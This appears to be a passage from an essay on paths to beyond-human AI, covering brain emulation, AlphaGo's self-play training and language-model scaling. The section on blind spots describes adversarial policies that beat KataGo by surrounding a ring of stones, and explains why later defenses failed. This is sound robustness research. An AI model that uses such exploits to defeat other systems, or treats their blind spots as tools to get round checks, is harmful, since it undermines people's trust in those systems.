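The people who build an emulation measure their success by how closely it matches the original, so even if all of this works, a perfect emulation of an average person would have average intelligence. Early emulations would probably be less able than their originals, since most errors in a brain do harm. Correcting those errors would make the emulations more intelligent, but only until they matched the originals.

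An emulation project measures success by how closely the emulation matches the original brain, so it can't use that measure to go past the original. The same problem arises for a program trained to imitate human text. Maize breeders didn't have this problem because they were trying to get more oil, and the best ear of one generation was the starting point for the next.

Researchers could also build a working emulation without learning what to change to make it more intelligent. Chalmers noted that brute-force copying could produce a human-level mind without much theory, just as a person can photocopy a book in a language they don't read. On a small scale, Shiu's team used the fly model to predict which neurons a fly needs for feeding without first having a theory of how the fly decides to eat.

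Copying a human brain may require some understanding of how neurons work. Forty years after the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* was published, researchers are still trying to find out which biological details a model needs, and a successful human emulation would mean that they had found out. But knowing what neurons do wouldn't explain why some arrangements of neurons are better at mathematics than others, which somebody trying to build a better mathematician would want to know.

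To get beyond the human level, the builders of a brain emulation have to do more than copy a brain. They could run the emulation faster, make many copies of it, edit it, or choose the ablest people to copy.

### Running the copy faster

A subjective year is the amount of thinking the original would do in a year. An emulation running at 100 times normal speed completes 100 subjective years per calendar year. If it divides its time between work and rest as a human researcher does, it also completes 100 working years. The table compares three ways to reach the same total.

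| Arrangement | Subjective years per copy, per calendar year | Total working years, per calendar year | Calendar time for one copy to do ten years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 copies at normal speed | 1 | 100,000 | 10 years |
| 1,000 copies at 100 times normal speed | 100 | 100,000 | 37 days |
| 1 copy at 100,000 times normal speed | 100,000 | 100,000 | 53 minutes |

Running an emulation faster is more useful than running many copies when each step of a task depends on the one before. A fast copy can do some things in an afternoon that a hundred thousand people can't, such as writing a novel or finishing a proof whose second half can't be started until the first is done, at least if the original person could eventually have done them.

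Speed helps much less with anything that has to happen in the outside world. Suppose a ten-year project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for laboratory results. At 100 times normal speed, the thinking takes about 33 days but the waiting still takes a year, so the project finishes about nine times sooner. Even infinite speed would make it only ten times faster. To an emulation running at 100 times normal speed, a five-year clinical trial would feel like 500 years. Computer experiments would also seem slower to the emulation, because the computer running them would not have sped up.

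According to Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?*, a mind that speeds up while its surroundings don't runs short of information. It has more time to reflect on each observation but receives fewer observations per hour of thought. Its decisions should improve, but there may be a limit to how much anyone can learn from the same facts. The shortage affects pure mathematics least and probably affects biology a lot.

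Hardware also limits how fast an emulation could run. At 100,000 times normal speed, the ten milliseconds that a signal needs to cross a brain would shrink to a ten-millionth of a second. Light travels only about 20 meters through optical fiber in that time, so the whole computer would have to fit within that distance, even if its chips added no delay. At 100 times normal speed, the limit is 20 kilometers, which is no constraint. The last row of the table may therefore be unachievable, while the middle row looks physically reasonable.

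### Making many copies

An emulated researcher would have to grow up and train only once. Its owners could save the trained mind and start as many copies as they had computers for. This would remove the delay that slows embryo selection.

The computers might be expensive. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simple neurons takes one to two terabytes of memory. Scaling up by the number of neurons gives 1,200 to 2,500 terabytes for a human brain. A leading AI chip in 2025 had 288 gigabytes of memory, so one human emulation would need about 4,000 to 9,000 chips, and a thousand copies would need millions. Running one copy faster doesn't require more memory, but the chips would have to exchange signals more quickly, which is already one of the main bottlenecks.

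There is also the question of what a crowd of copies can do that one can't. They can divide up a task with many separate parts, such as checking a million lines of code. They are less good at correcting one another. When *n* people estimate something and their errors have a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ with one another, the error of their average has a standard deviation of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

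If a thousand people each estimate a quantity with a standard error of σ, and their errors are unrelated, the standard error of their average is about 3 percent of σ. If their errors correlate at 0.5, it is 71 percent, and adding another million people would hardly reduce it. Copies of one mind have the same education and the same blind spots, so at first their errors would correlate strongly. Their owners could have them study different subjects so that they think less alike, but then copying would save less training.

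Hutter doubts more generally that adding individuals makes a group more intelligent. An ant colony seems cleverer than an ant, but it isn't obvious that colonies keep getting cleverer as they grow, and he sees no clear tendency for decisions to improve as more people take part in them. He accepts, however, that a larger society can produce more inventions per year. Human history supports this, since much of what people can do depends on accumulated culture, and a society of fast copies could accumulate it quickly.

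Choosing whom to copy would raise average ability a great deal. Selecting the best of ten embryos gains about 7 IQ points, whereas a laboratory that could copy anyone could fill every post with the best person in the field. But copying wouldn't raise the maximum, because an exact copy of the most intelligent human is no more intelligent than that human, and so isn't AI+. Current scanning methods also destroy the brain, so a brilliant 30-year-old is unlikely to volunteer. People might also be chosen because others trust them. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* examines the hope that emulations could multiply the work of such people while advanced AI is arriving.

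### Whether speed is intelligence

Chalmers stipulates that speed alone doesn't count as greater intelligence, so by his rule none of the copies in the table is more intelligent than the original. But the best argument against relying on that rule is his own example of a being that does the Manhattan Project's work in a second. He thought the gap between that being and us would be at least as large as the gap between a human and a dog. The project took five years, or about 158 million seconds, so a simulated team would need to run about 158 million times faster than the real one. The example works only for the project's thinking, since enriching uranium can't be done in a second. Chalmers concluded that even if no algorithm could be much better than a human brain, speed and numbers might still produce something very close to superintelligence.

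Hutter doubts that anyone can draw a clear boundary between higher speed and greater intelligence. If a mind and its surroundings speed up together, they interact as before, and the mind might not even notice. If only the mind speeds up, it can think longer before each move and will tend to choose better moves, which an observer could easily take for greater intelligence. Many search and planning programs likewise give better answers when they have more computation. But Hutter also considers two programs that always give the same answers, one faster than the other. Few people would call the faster one more intelligent. He adds that in complex situations, especially those involving learning, many algorithms stop improving before they reach the best answer, however much computation they have.

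The disagreement depends on whether the test is timed. The fast copy would beat its original on a timed test but get the same score on an untimed one. Chess players use a clock, and intelligence tests for people are often timed. In *Hutter on Singularity*, Robin Hanson reads Hutter as unsure whether anything can be much more intelligent than a human, as opposed to just faster, but sure that there is plenty of room for improvement overall.

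Chalmers's rule is better for deciding whether a method is extendible, because it separates problems that people would eventually solve from those they never would. The timed test is a better guide to what would happen in practice, because a company that could do a century of software design in a year would overtake its competitors even if none of its workers was a genius.

### Hanson's emulation economy

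In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Hanson works out in detail what a world with fast copies of human minds, but no better minds, might be like. He expects employers to make enormous numbers of copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people. Another worker would cost only the hardware to run it, so competition would push wages down to about that cost. A typical emulation would think roughly a thousand times faster than a human but would still have ordinary human feelings and habits.

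Such an economy might grow extremely fast. Hutter cites Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. The two transitions sped up growth by factors of roughly 280 and 60. If the next transition sped it up by a similar factor, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson's own estimate is that it would double every month, or possibly every week. Doubling every month would multiply the economy by about 4,000 in a year. Two transitions are weak evidence about a third, but if Hanson is even roughly right, emulation could transform the world without meeting Chalmers's definition of AI+.

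Hanson doesn't expect a clever redesign to make emulated minds much better. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage in which he compares brains to ecosystems, cities and economies, where the overall plan matters less than a mass of useful detail. Fixing one flaw in the plan therefore wouldn't greatly improve the whole. He was arguing against the idea that a single AI could suddenly redesign itself and take over the world, but the argument applies just as well to editing an emulation.

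Hanson's comparison is plausible, but he doesn't prove it. Neuron counts support his claim that human and primate brains differ only modestly, but comparing the capybara with the macaque shows that brain design can matter too. Muehlhauser agreed with a reader's complaint that the works Hanson cites make weaker claims than he does.

Another commenter, J Storrs Hall, objected to the premise that emulation is likely this century and AI is not. Developments since then support his objection. AI systems already do a good deal of skilled intellectual work, while the most advanced emulation is of a fly and can't remember anything. If AI stays ahead, there may never be an economy of emulations without AI.

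### Editing the copy

Of the four additions, only editing could enable an individual mind to solve problems that the original never would have. Chalmers expected that the theory needed for editing could come later, from experiments on the emulation.

Such experiments would be much easier than experiments on a living person. Researchers could make a thousand copies, change something different in each and give them all the same tests. Each test could start from the same saved state, so no copy would do better merely from practice. If the tests took a subjective month and the copies ran at 100 times normal speed, the results would be ready in about seven hours. The researchers could then discard the harmful changes, combine some of the helpful ones and start again. Thirty rounds would take nine days, whereas thirty generations of human breeding would take 750 years.

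Engineers may also be able to make improvements that evolution could not. Natural selection would have eliminated a change that made people slightly cleverer but doubled the brain's need for food, but an emulation's owners might be willing to pay for the extra electricity.

An emulation would be hard to improve because almost everything in a brain affects something else. A change that sharpened its attention might also make it anxious or rigid, and most random changes to a system that already works well make it worse. Adding neurons is perhaps the most obvious improvement, but it is difficult in an adult brain. The human genes that enlarged the cortex act while the brain is growing, and the new cells make their connections as it develops. Anyone adding a billion neurons to an adult brain would have to know how to connect them, or simulate growth and learning well enough for the brain to connect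 them itself.

If researchers keep whatever changes raise an emulation's test score, they may get a mind that is better at the test but not more intelligent in general, a problem that Tryon's maze-bright rats illustrate. Each failed edit might also create a damaged person, possibly one in distress, which is a strong reason not to try large numbers of edits quickly.

Experiments on emulated animals could settle much of this long before anyone emulates a human. Researchers would need an emulated fly, fish or mouse that learned as well as the real animal. They could then edit it and test whether it improved at tasks they had not used to choose the edits. They would also want to know whether the gains from several edits added up or canceled out, whether an edit that helped one animal helped others, and whether a theory could predict good edits. If improvements were common and kept adding up,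 Chalmers's hope would look justified. If nearly every edit did harm, or the gains ran out after the first few, emulation would look like the dead end he suspected it was on its own. No existing emulation learns well enough for the first of these tests.

The fly videos of 2026 suggest that training could also complicate brain emulation. Mineault describes projects that trained a flexible program on top of the fly's wiring, or used training to adjust the wiring itself, and remarks that the connectome is then irrelevant. Similarly, the more the owners of an emulated person let training change it, the less its abilities would come from the copied brain, and the method they were extending would be machine learning.

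## From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

Machine learning has already taken one difficult skill, playing Go, far beyond the human level. In October 2015 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1. In January 2017 a later version won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. Chalmers allowed decades for the step from AI to AI+, but the equivalent step in Go took about fifteen months.

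In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a typical game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every continuation.

### The first AlphaGo

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a program with a policy network, which proposes moves, and a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. A tree search uses both networks to look ahead.

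The researchers first trained the policy network to imitate human players, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. In games it had not seen, it predicted the human player's move 57.0 percent of the time, compared with 44.4 percent for the best earlier program. They then had a copy of the network play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted it to favor moves that led to wins. The copy beat the original in more than 80 percent of games.

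The network trained to imitate people nevertheless worked better as part of the search. The researchers attributed this to people considering a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. Human games were therefore a useful start, but the aim was to win, so the need to resemble people did not limit the program the way it limits a brain emulation.

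### One cycle of AlphaGo Zero's training

The next program, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games at all. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, gave a single network both jobs. For any position it produces a probability for each move, *p*, and a value, *v*, between −1 for a certain loss and +1 for a certain win. The network started with random settings, so at first its moves were random too. Training then repeated this cycle:

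1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds.
2. Each simulation follows one line of play from the current position until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network judges that position, and the program updates the average value of every move along the line.
3. After the simulations, the program counts how often it tried each move. The counts become a new set of probabilities, *π*, from which it picks the move to play.
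4. When the game ends, the rules determine the result, *z*, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
5. Training adjusts the network on positions from the latest 500,000 games, so that *p* moves closer to *π* and *v* moves closer to *z*.
6. The adjusted network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55 percent, it takes over as the player that produces the training games.

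Within a simulation, the program always follows the move with the highest sum Q + U. Q is the average value found so far after that move, and U is a bonus for moves that deserve more attention:

U = c × p × √(simulations so far) / (1 + simulations of this move)

Here c is a constant. The bonus is large for moves that the network likes and shrinks as the search tries them.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60 percent and move B only 5 percent. At first the search mostly tries A, but a few moves later it keeps reaching positions where the player has lost a group of stones, so A's average falls. B's bonus has grown by then, and when the search tries B, it finds good positions and returns to it. If B ends up with 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations, its new probability is 75 percent. Training then raises the network's estimate for B from 5 percent toward 75. In similar positions later,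 the search will start with B and can use its simulations to look further ahead.

The search finds better moves than the network alone because it combines many evaluations of later positions, where the consequences of a move are easier to see. Some simulations also reach the end of the game, where the rules give an exact score. Training can therefore start from random play, because the network can first learn to evaluate positions near the end, and those evaluations then help it learn to evaluate earlier ones.

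The training step minimizes a single quantity:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

The first part is the error in predicting the winner. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those from the search. (The full formula also has a small penalty that discourages extreme settings.)

### Playing like people and playing well

To compare self-play with imitation, the researchers trained a network of the same design on human games. They then tested both networks on games between professionals.

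| | Human games | Self-play, 3 days | Self-play, 40 days, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted | 54.3% | 49.0% | 51.3% |
| Error in predicting the winner (lower is better) | 0.207 | 0.177 | 0.180 |

The network trained on human games was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-play program beat it within the first 24 hours of training. The self-play program was also better at predicting who would win the professionals' games.

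After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat that version 100–0, using 4 of Google's specialized AI chips while the older version used 48. It rediscovered many standard corner sequences from human play and later favored some new ones. Human beginners learn early about "ladders", long capturing sequences that can cross the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

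### What an Elo gap means

Researchers compare game programs using Elo ratings, which they calculate from match results. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A gap of 200 points means winning about 76 percent of games. These are the ratings from DeepMind's tournament, with five seconds of thinking time per move:

| Program | Elo |
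|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master (won 60–0 against professionals) | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating was 327 points above AlphaGo Master's, which implies that it would win about 87 percent of their games. It won 89 of 100 in a match with longer thinking times. Master was first trained on human games, but it also used hand-designed features that AlphaGo Zero lacked, so human data may not explain the whole gap.

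Search added 2,130 points to AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search. Nobody has played enough games to check this figure, which is inferred from results against opponents of intermediate strength. But the network alone was slightly weaker than the program that beat Fan Hui, so AlphaGo Zero needed search to play at a superhuman level as well as to learn.

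### One algorithm for three games

The third program, AlphaZero, applied nearly the same algorithm to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports 100-game matches against a leading program in each game. AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72 against the chess program Stockfish, won 90 and lost 8 against the shogi program Elmo, and won 60–40 at Go against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. In chess it examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

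According to Google DeepMind (2018), AlphaZero passed Stockfish after 4 hours of training, Elmo after 2 and AlphaGo Lee after 30, but it used 5,000 specialized chips just to generate its training games.

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that a method can be both general and strong. Only the method is general, however, because the researchers trained a separate network for each game, and each network cannot do anything except play its own game. Getting better at Go therefore does not improve scientific reasoning or any of the other capacities that Chalmers wanted his measure to track.

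### Architecture and scale

Some of AlphaGo Zero's advantage came from the design of its network. Silver and colleagues tested this by training four designs on the same two million games of self-play. Two used separate networks for moves and values, as in AlphaGo Lee, and two used a single network for both. One design in each pair used AlphaGo Lee's simple stack of layers, and the other used a residual structure, in which signals can skip layers.

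The residual design added more than 600 Elo points, and combining the two networks added about 600 more. The total gain of about 1,200 points corresponds to winning odds of about 1,000 to 1. The residual networks were also deeper, with 39 layers in the main stack instead of 12, so the gain isn't purely architectural. Connections that skip layers make very deep networks easier to train, so the design made the extra scale usable, much as the primate brain plan makes it easier to add neurons. Combining the networks also saved computation, but the researchers thought it mattered more that one network had to learn features useful for both jobs.

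Extra hardware during play had added much less strength. The original AlphaGo, running on many machines with 22 times as many graphics chips, won 77 percent of its games against a single-machine version, which corresponds to a lead of about 210 Elo points.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured the effect of scale more cleanly by training about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Hex is convenient because researchers can change the board's size and an existing program plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9. Jones varied the depth and width of the networks and the length of training, then took the best result for each amount of computation.

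Over most of the range, ten times as much training computation added about 500 Elo points, and a player with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two thirds of the games. Progress was smooth until play was perfect, without sudden jumps that might indicate a key insight. Each step up in board size multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven.

Jones also found that training and search can replace each other. With ten times as much training, a program could reach the same strength with about one fifteenth of the search. Jones did not test whether Go follows the same curve as Hex. If it does, matching the 1,200 points from the better network design would take about 250 times as much training computation.

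*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes results similar to those for Hex in Connect Four and Pentago, where playing strength also rose predictably with network size. Better design and greater scale both made these programs stronger, and better design reduced the scale they needed.

### What made the extension possible

Go has exact rules, so the search could compute exactly what position would follow from any sequence of moves. The program could also practice almost without limit. The 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games, always against an opponent of about its own strength. The rules also determined who had won each game, so the program didn't need a human expert to judge the result.

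As in the Illinois maize breeding, each round started from the best result of the last one, but a round took less than an hour on average instead of a year.

Few skills meet all these conditions. Mathematics and programming come fairly close, since computers can check a formal proof or run tests on a program. A business plan or a political decision has no exact rules to simulate, and people may disagree for years about whether it succeeded.

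These programs show that people can build something that plays Go better than any person. In Chalmers's notation, with G as skill at Go, this is G′(humans) > G(humans). The programs are weaker evidence for amplification, because DeepMind's researchers, not AlphaGo, designed AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero improved its own network, but only within an algorithm that the researchers had written.

### How far ahead the programs are

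A match in July 2026 gave a new measure of the gap between people and machines at Go. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that the top-ranked human, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo, the strongest Go program, 2–1. Shin received a two-stone handicap, worth roughly 18 points according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. Before the match, he had said that beating AI in an even game is currently impossible (IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*).

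The result was a surprise because some analysts had thought that a human might need six stones. Three games are too few to be conclusive, and Shin wasn't confident that he could win consistently with two stones. Still, the gap may be smaller than the Elo ratings suggest. One possible reason is that the best players are not enormously far from perfect play, which would limit how far anyone could surpass them. Perfect play in Go is unknown, so we can't check this as Jones did in Hex.

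Human players have also improved. Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」…囲碁世界1位の申真諝九段、1敗の後に2連勝で逆転* (2026) says that the AlphaGo of 2016 would need three stones to play KataGo evenly. If so, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, may now be at least as strong as the program that beat Lee. Park Jung-sang, a professional player and commentator, attributed the improvement to ten years of constant training with AI.

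### Blind spots

Superhuman Go programs can still lose to opponents that play badly. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary solely to beat a fixed version of KataGo, using about 14 percent as much computation as KataGo's own training. The adversary won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, yet it lost to human amateurs.

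The adversary let KataGo build a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. More search helped, but the adversary still won 72 percent of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. An expert player on the team learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer, winning even after giving a KataGo bot a nine-stone handicap. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the same kind of attack works on several other superhuman programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

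Such results also show a weakness in Elo ratings, which are based on the assumption that a player who beats a strong opponent will beat a weaker one. KataGo beats amateurs, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary, so no set of ratings can fit all three results. KataGo is far better than people in the positions that normally arise between strong players but worse than an amateur in a few strange ones.

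KataGo's developers tried to fix the problem in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. This stopped the original adversary, but with further training the adversary was soon winning 47 percent of games against an updated KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three remedies more thoroughly:

- More practice on ring positions. A new adversary won 65 percent of games against KataGo's December 2023 version. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work, says this fell to 27 percent when KataGo searched 16 times as much. But another adversary won 56 percent against the May 2024 version even at that higher level of search.
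- Repeated attack and defense. Over nine rounds, KataGo learned to beat each adversary in turn. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computation, then won 81 percent of games against the final version at a moderate level of search.
- A different architecture. The team replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board in a different way. The resulting program played at a professional level but still lost to ring attacks.

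The weakness probably comes from self-play. A commenter in the online discussion of *Beyond the Board* points out that rings are rare when a program plays against itself, so it gets little practice with them. Self-play like AlphaGo Zero's can produce unlimited games, but only of limited variety. Wang and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which might help but would take more computation.

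By mid-2026 KataGo had added support for transformers, which are generally stronger for the same amount of computation. Tseng and colleagues' experiment gives little reason to expect that this change alone will remove the blind spot. Shin's victory that summer did not depend on the blind spot, since published accounts say he won by securing territory and, in the second game, prevailing in an ordinary fight in the center.

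## Language models: scale, design and training beyond human examples

Developers first train a language model to predict text that people wrote, much as the first AlphaGo learned to predict human moves. Like brain emulation, this training aims to match an original. Yet language models have not levelled off at about the ability of the people who wrote their training text, partly because predicting text can require more ability than writing it and partly because developers now follow prediction with other kinds of training.

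### Predicting the next word

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that came next in the text more probable. Developers score the model by its loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the right token. A probability of 50 percent gives a loss of 0.69, and 1 percent gives 4.6.

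In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and found that a short formula fits their losses well:

loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term falls as N grows, and the third falls as D grows. The constant is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because there is always more than one way a person could have continued a sentence.

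Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the computation should be used to train a model with about 3.2 times as many parameters on about 3.2 times as much data. The table starts from Chinchilla, the model trained for that paper.

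| | Chinchilla | 10 times the computation | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 221 billion | 700 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.056 | 0.038 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.163 | 0.118 | 0.086 |
| Total loss | 1.937 | 1.865 | 1.814 |
| Typical probability of the right token | 14.4% | 15.5% | 16.3% |

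Ten times the computation makes the right token about one percentage point more probable. That sounds like very little, but it adds up over a long text. The larger model would give a typical passage of a thousand tokens a probability about 10^31 times higher than Chinchilla would. The next tenfold increase buys less than the first, and it takes about a hundred times the computation to halve the part of the loss that training can remove. (Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, later refitted the formula to the same experiments. With their constants, the first improvement is about a quarter smaller.)

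### Lower loss and greater intelligence

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes loss as a measure of how well a model compresses text. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining, the first stage of training.

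However, loss does not measure intelligence. It gives every token the same weight, so predicting that "America" comes after "the United States of" counts as much as finding the decisive step in a proof. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at next-token prediction than even small language models. If loss measured intelligence, those models would already have been superhuman, yet they could not reliably follow a simple argument.

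Yudkowsky has pointed out that predicting a text can be harder than writing it, so the writers' ability does not limit how much ability the task can require. Suppose somebody multiplies the primes 89 and 97 and writes "8,633 = 89 × 97". A model that reads "8,633 =" and predicts the rest has to find the factors, which is harder than multiplying them. Similarly, scientists can copy results from an instrument into an article, but a model predicting those results has to work out what the instrument would have shown.

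A model can fail to predict some tokens, such as the prime factors of a given number, and every model does fail when the primes are large enough. But training rewards any understanding that improves the model's predictions, whether or not the writer had it. The model also has to predict text by chemists, lawyers and programmers in dozens of languages, and no single writer knows all of that.

A model that learns from many people can avoid mistakes they make individually. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a model on chess games between weak players, none with an Elo rating above 1,000. When the model always played the move it rated most probable, it reached a rating of about 1,500, enough to win about 95 percent of games against the best players it had learned from. The players made different mistakes, so the most common move was usually better than any one player's choice. A model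 trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not clearly surpass them, which the researchers attributed to less variety in the games. Averaging can't remove an error that every player makes, just as it can't remove one shared by all copies of an emulated mind.

So imitation can produce a system somewhat better than the people it imitates, at least where their errors differ. But a good predictor gives the likely continuation of a text, even when it is wrong. A confused argument will probably be followed by more confusion, and a model that can solve a problem may still write the answer a typical student would give.

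### How much came from scale

To divide progress between scale and design, we need a measure of capability that works across several years. Single benchmarks don't, because early models get almost everything wrong and later ones get almost everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

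score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. GPT-4, from March 2023, comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

Ho and colleagues compared capability with training computation and estimated that algorithmic efficiency improved about sixfold a year. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the computation used to train leading models grew four- or fivefold a year over a similar period. If total progress is the product of the two, then on a logarithmic scale design contributed a little over half of it and scale the rest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that researchers usually can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they attribute to it whatever growth in capability the computation doesn't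 explain. Design's share therefore includes gains that aren't strictly from design, such as those from better training data.

More recent figures suggest an even larger role for design. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that capabilities had grown in recent years mainly through algorithmic progress, and that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25, so these models used at most about five times as much. Efficiency gains of sixfold a year would compound to a factor of 216 over three years. On those numbers, scale accounts for less than a quarter of the progress since GPT-4.

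That calculation is rough, because it compares two companies and because Kaplan also says that public estimates of Anthropic's computation have typically been too high. It may also leave out the largest models. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's models, so Anthropic's biggest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the philosopher Toby Ord also says that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Larger training runs still make models more capable, but they no longer explain most of the improvement.

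A more basic difficulty is that the benefit of a design can depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), started from an estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed the main improvements one by one from small models and could explain less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from replacing LSTMs, networks that process text one token at a time, with transformers, which compare all the tokens in a passage with one another. The transformer's advantage is modest in small models but grows with the amount of computation. Developers at the frontier therefore gained a factor of tens of thousands, while those with small models gained far less.

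An earlier analysis, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), concluded that gains of this kind were negligible. But it fitted curves to results that many laboratories had published under different conditions. Gundlach and colleagues ran both designs themselves at several sizes, which is a much better way to detect such a difference.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes the consequence with two formulas. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the training computation. The usual assumption is that

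capability = A × T

so better algorithms always help. In an extreme version of what Gundlach and colleagues found,

capability = min(A, T) × T

With A at 100 and T at 10, capability is 10 × 10 = 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, because there isn't enough computation to use the better algorithms, but doubling T raises capability to 400. The real relation must lie between the two formulas. The transformer, like the plan of the primate brain, makes adding more of the same parts worthwhile.

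This suggests that a shortage of computing power would slow algorithmic progress too, as Gundlach and colleagues warn. But developers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they were working at large scales. With less computing power, they might have looked for different algorithms.

### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, argues that researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps at first, but then a general method that uses more computation overtakes the program. Chess programs full of expert knowledge lost to programs that searched more positions, and the same happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton concluded that researchers should concentrate on search and learning, the two methods that keep improving as computers get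 faster.

Sutton's "bitter lesson" is not that only scale matters, though people often read it that way. The transformer, for example, was a human invention, and its advantage is that it lets a model make better use of computation. Sutton also doesn't regard language models as a clear case of the lesson. In a 2025 interview he called them a dead end, because they learn from what people wrote rather than from the results of their own actions.

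Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for work on deep learning, reached a similar verdict for different reasons, and left Meta to found a company that works on another architecture. LeCun's first argument is about errors. If each token has a small chance *e* of taking an answer irretrievably off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is

(1 − e)^n

With an error rate of one in a thousand per token, an answer of 10,000 tokens would succeed about once in 22,000 attempts. The second argument is that text contains too little about the physical world. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models of early 2024 were trained on.

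The results of 2026 count against both arguments. Models now complete tasks that need far more than 10,000 tokens, so either their errors are extremely rare or, more plausibly, they notice and correct many of them, which the formula doesn't allow for. As for the physical world, Anthropic reports that its Claude Fable 5.2 can control robots in tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi quotes an employee's remark that "robotics will fall to the bitter lesson too" and the company's statement that the model beat most specialized systems on a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot.

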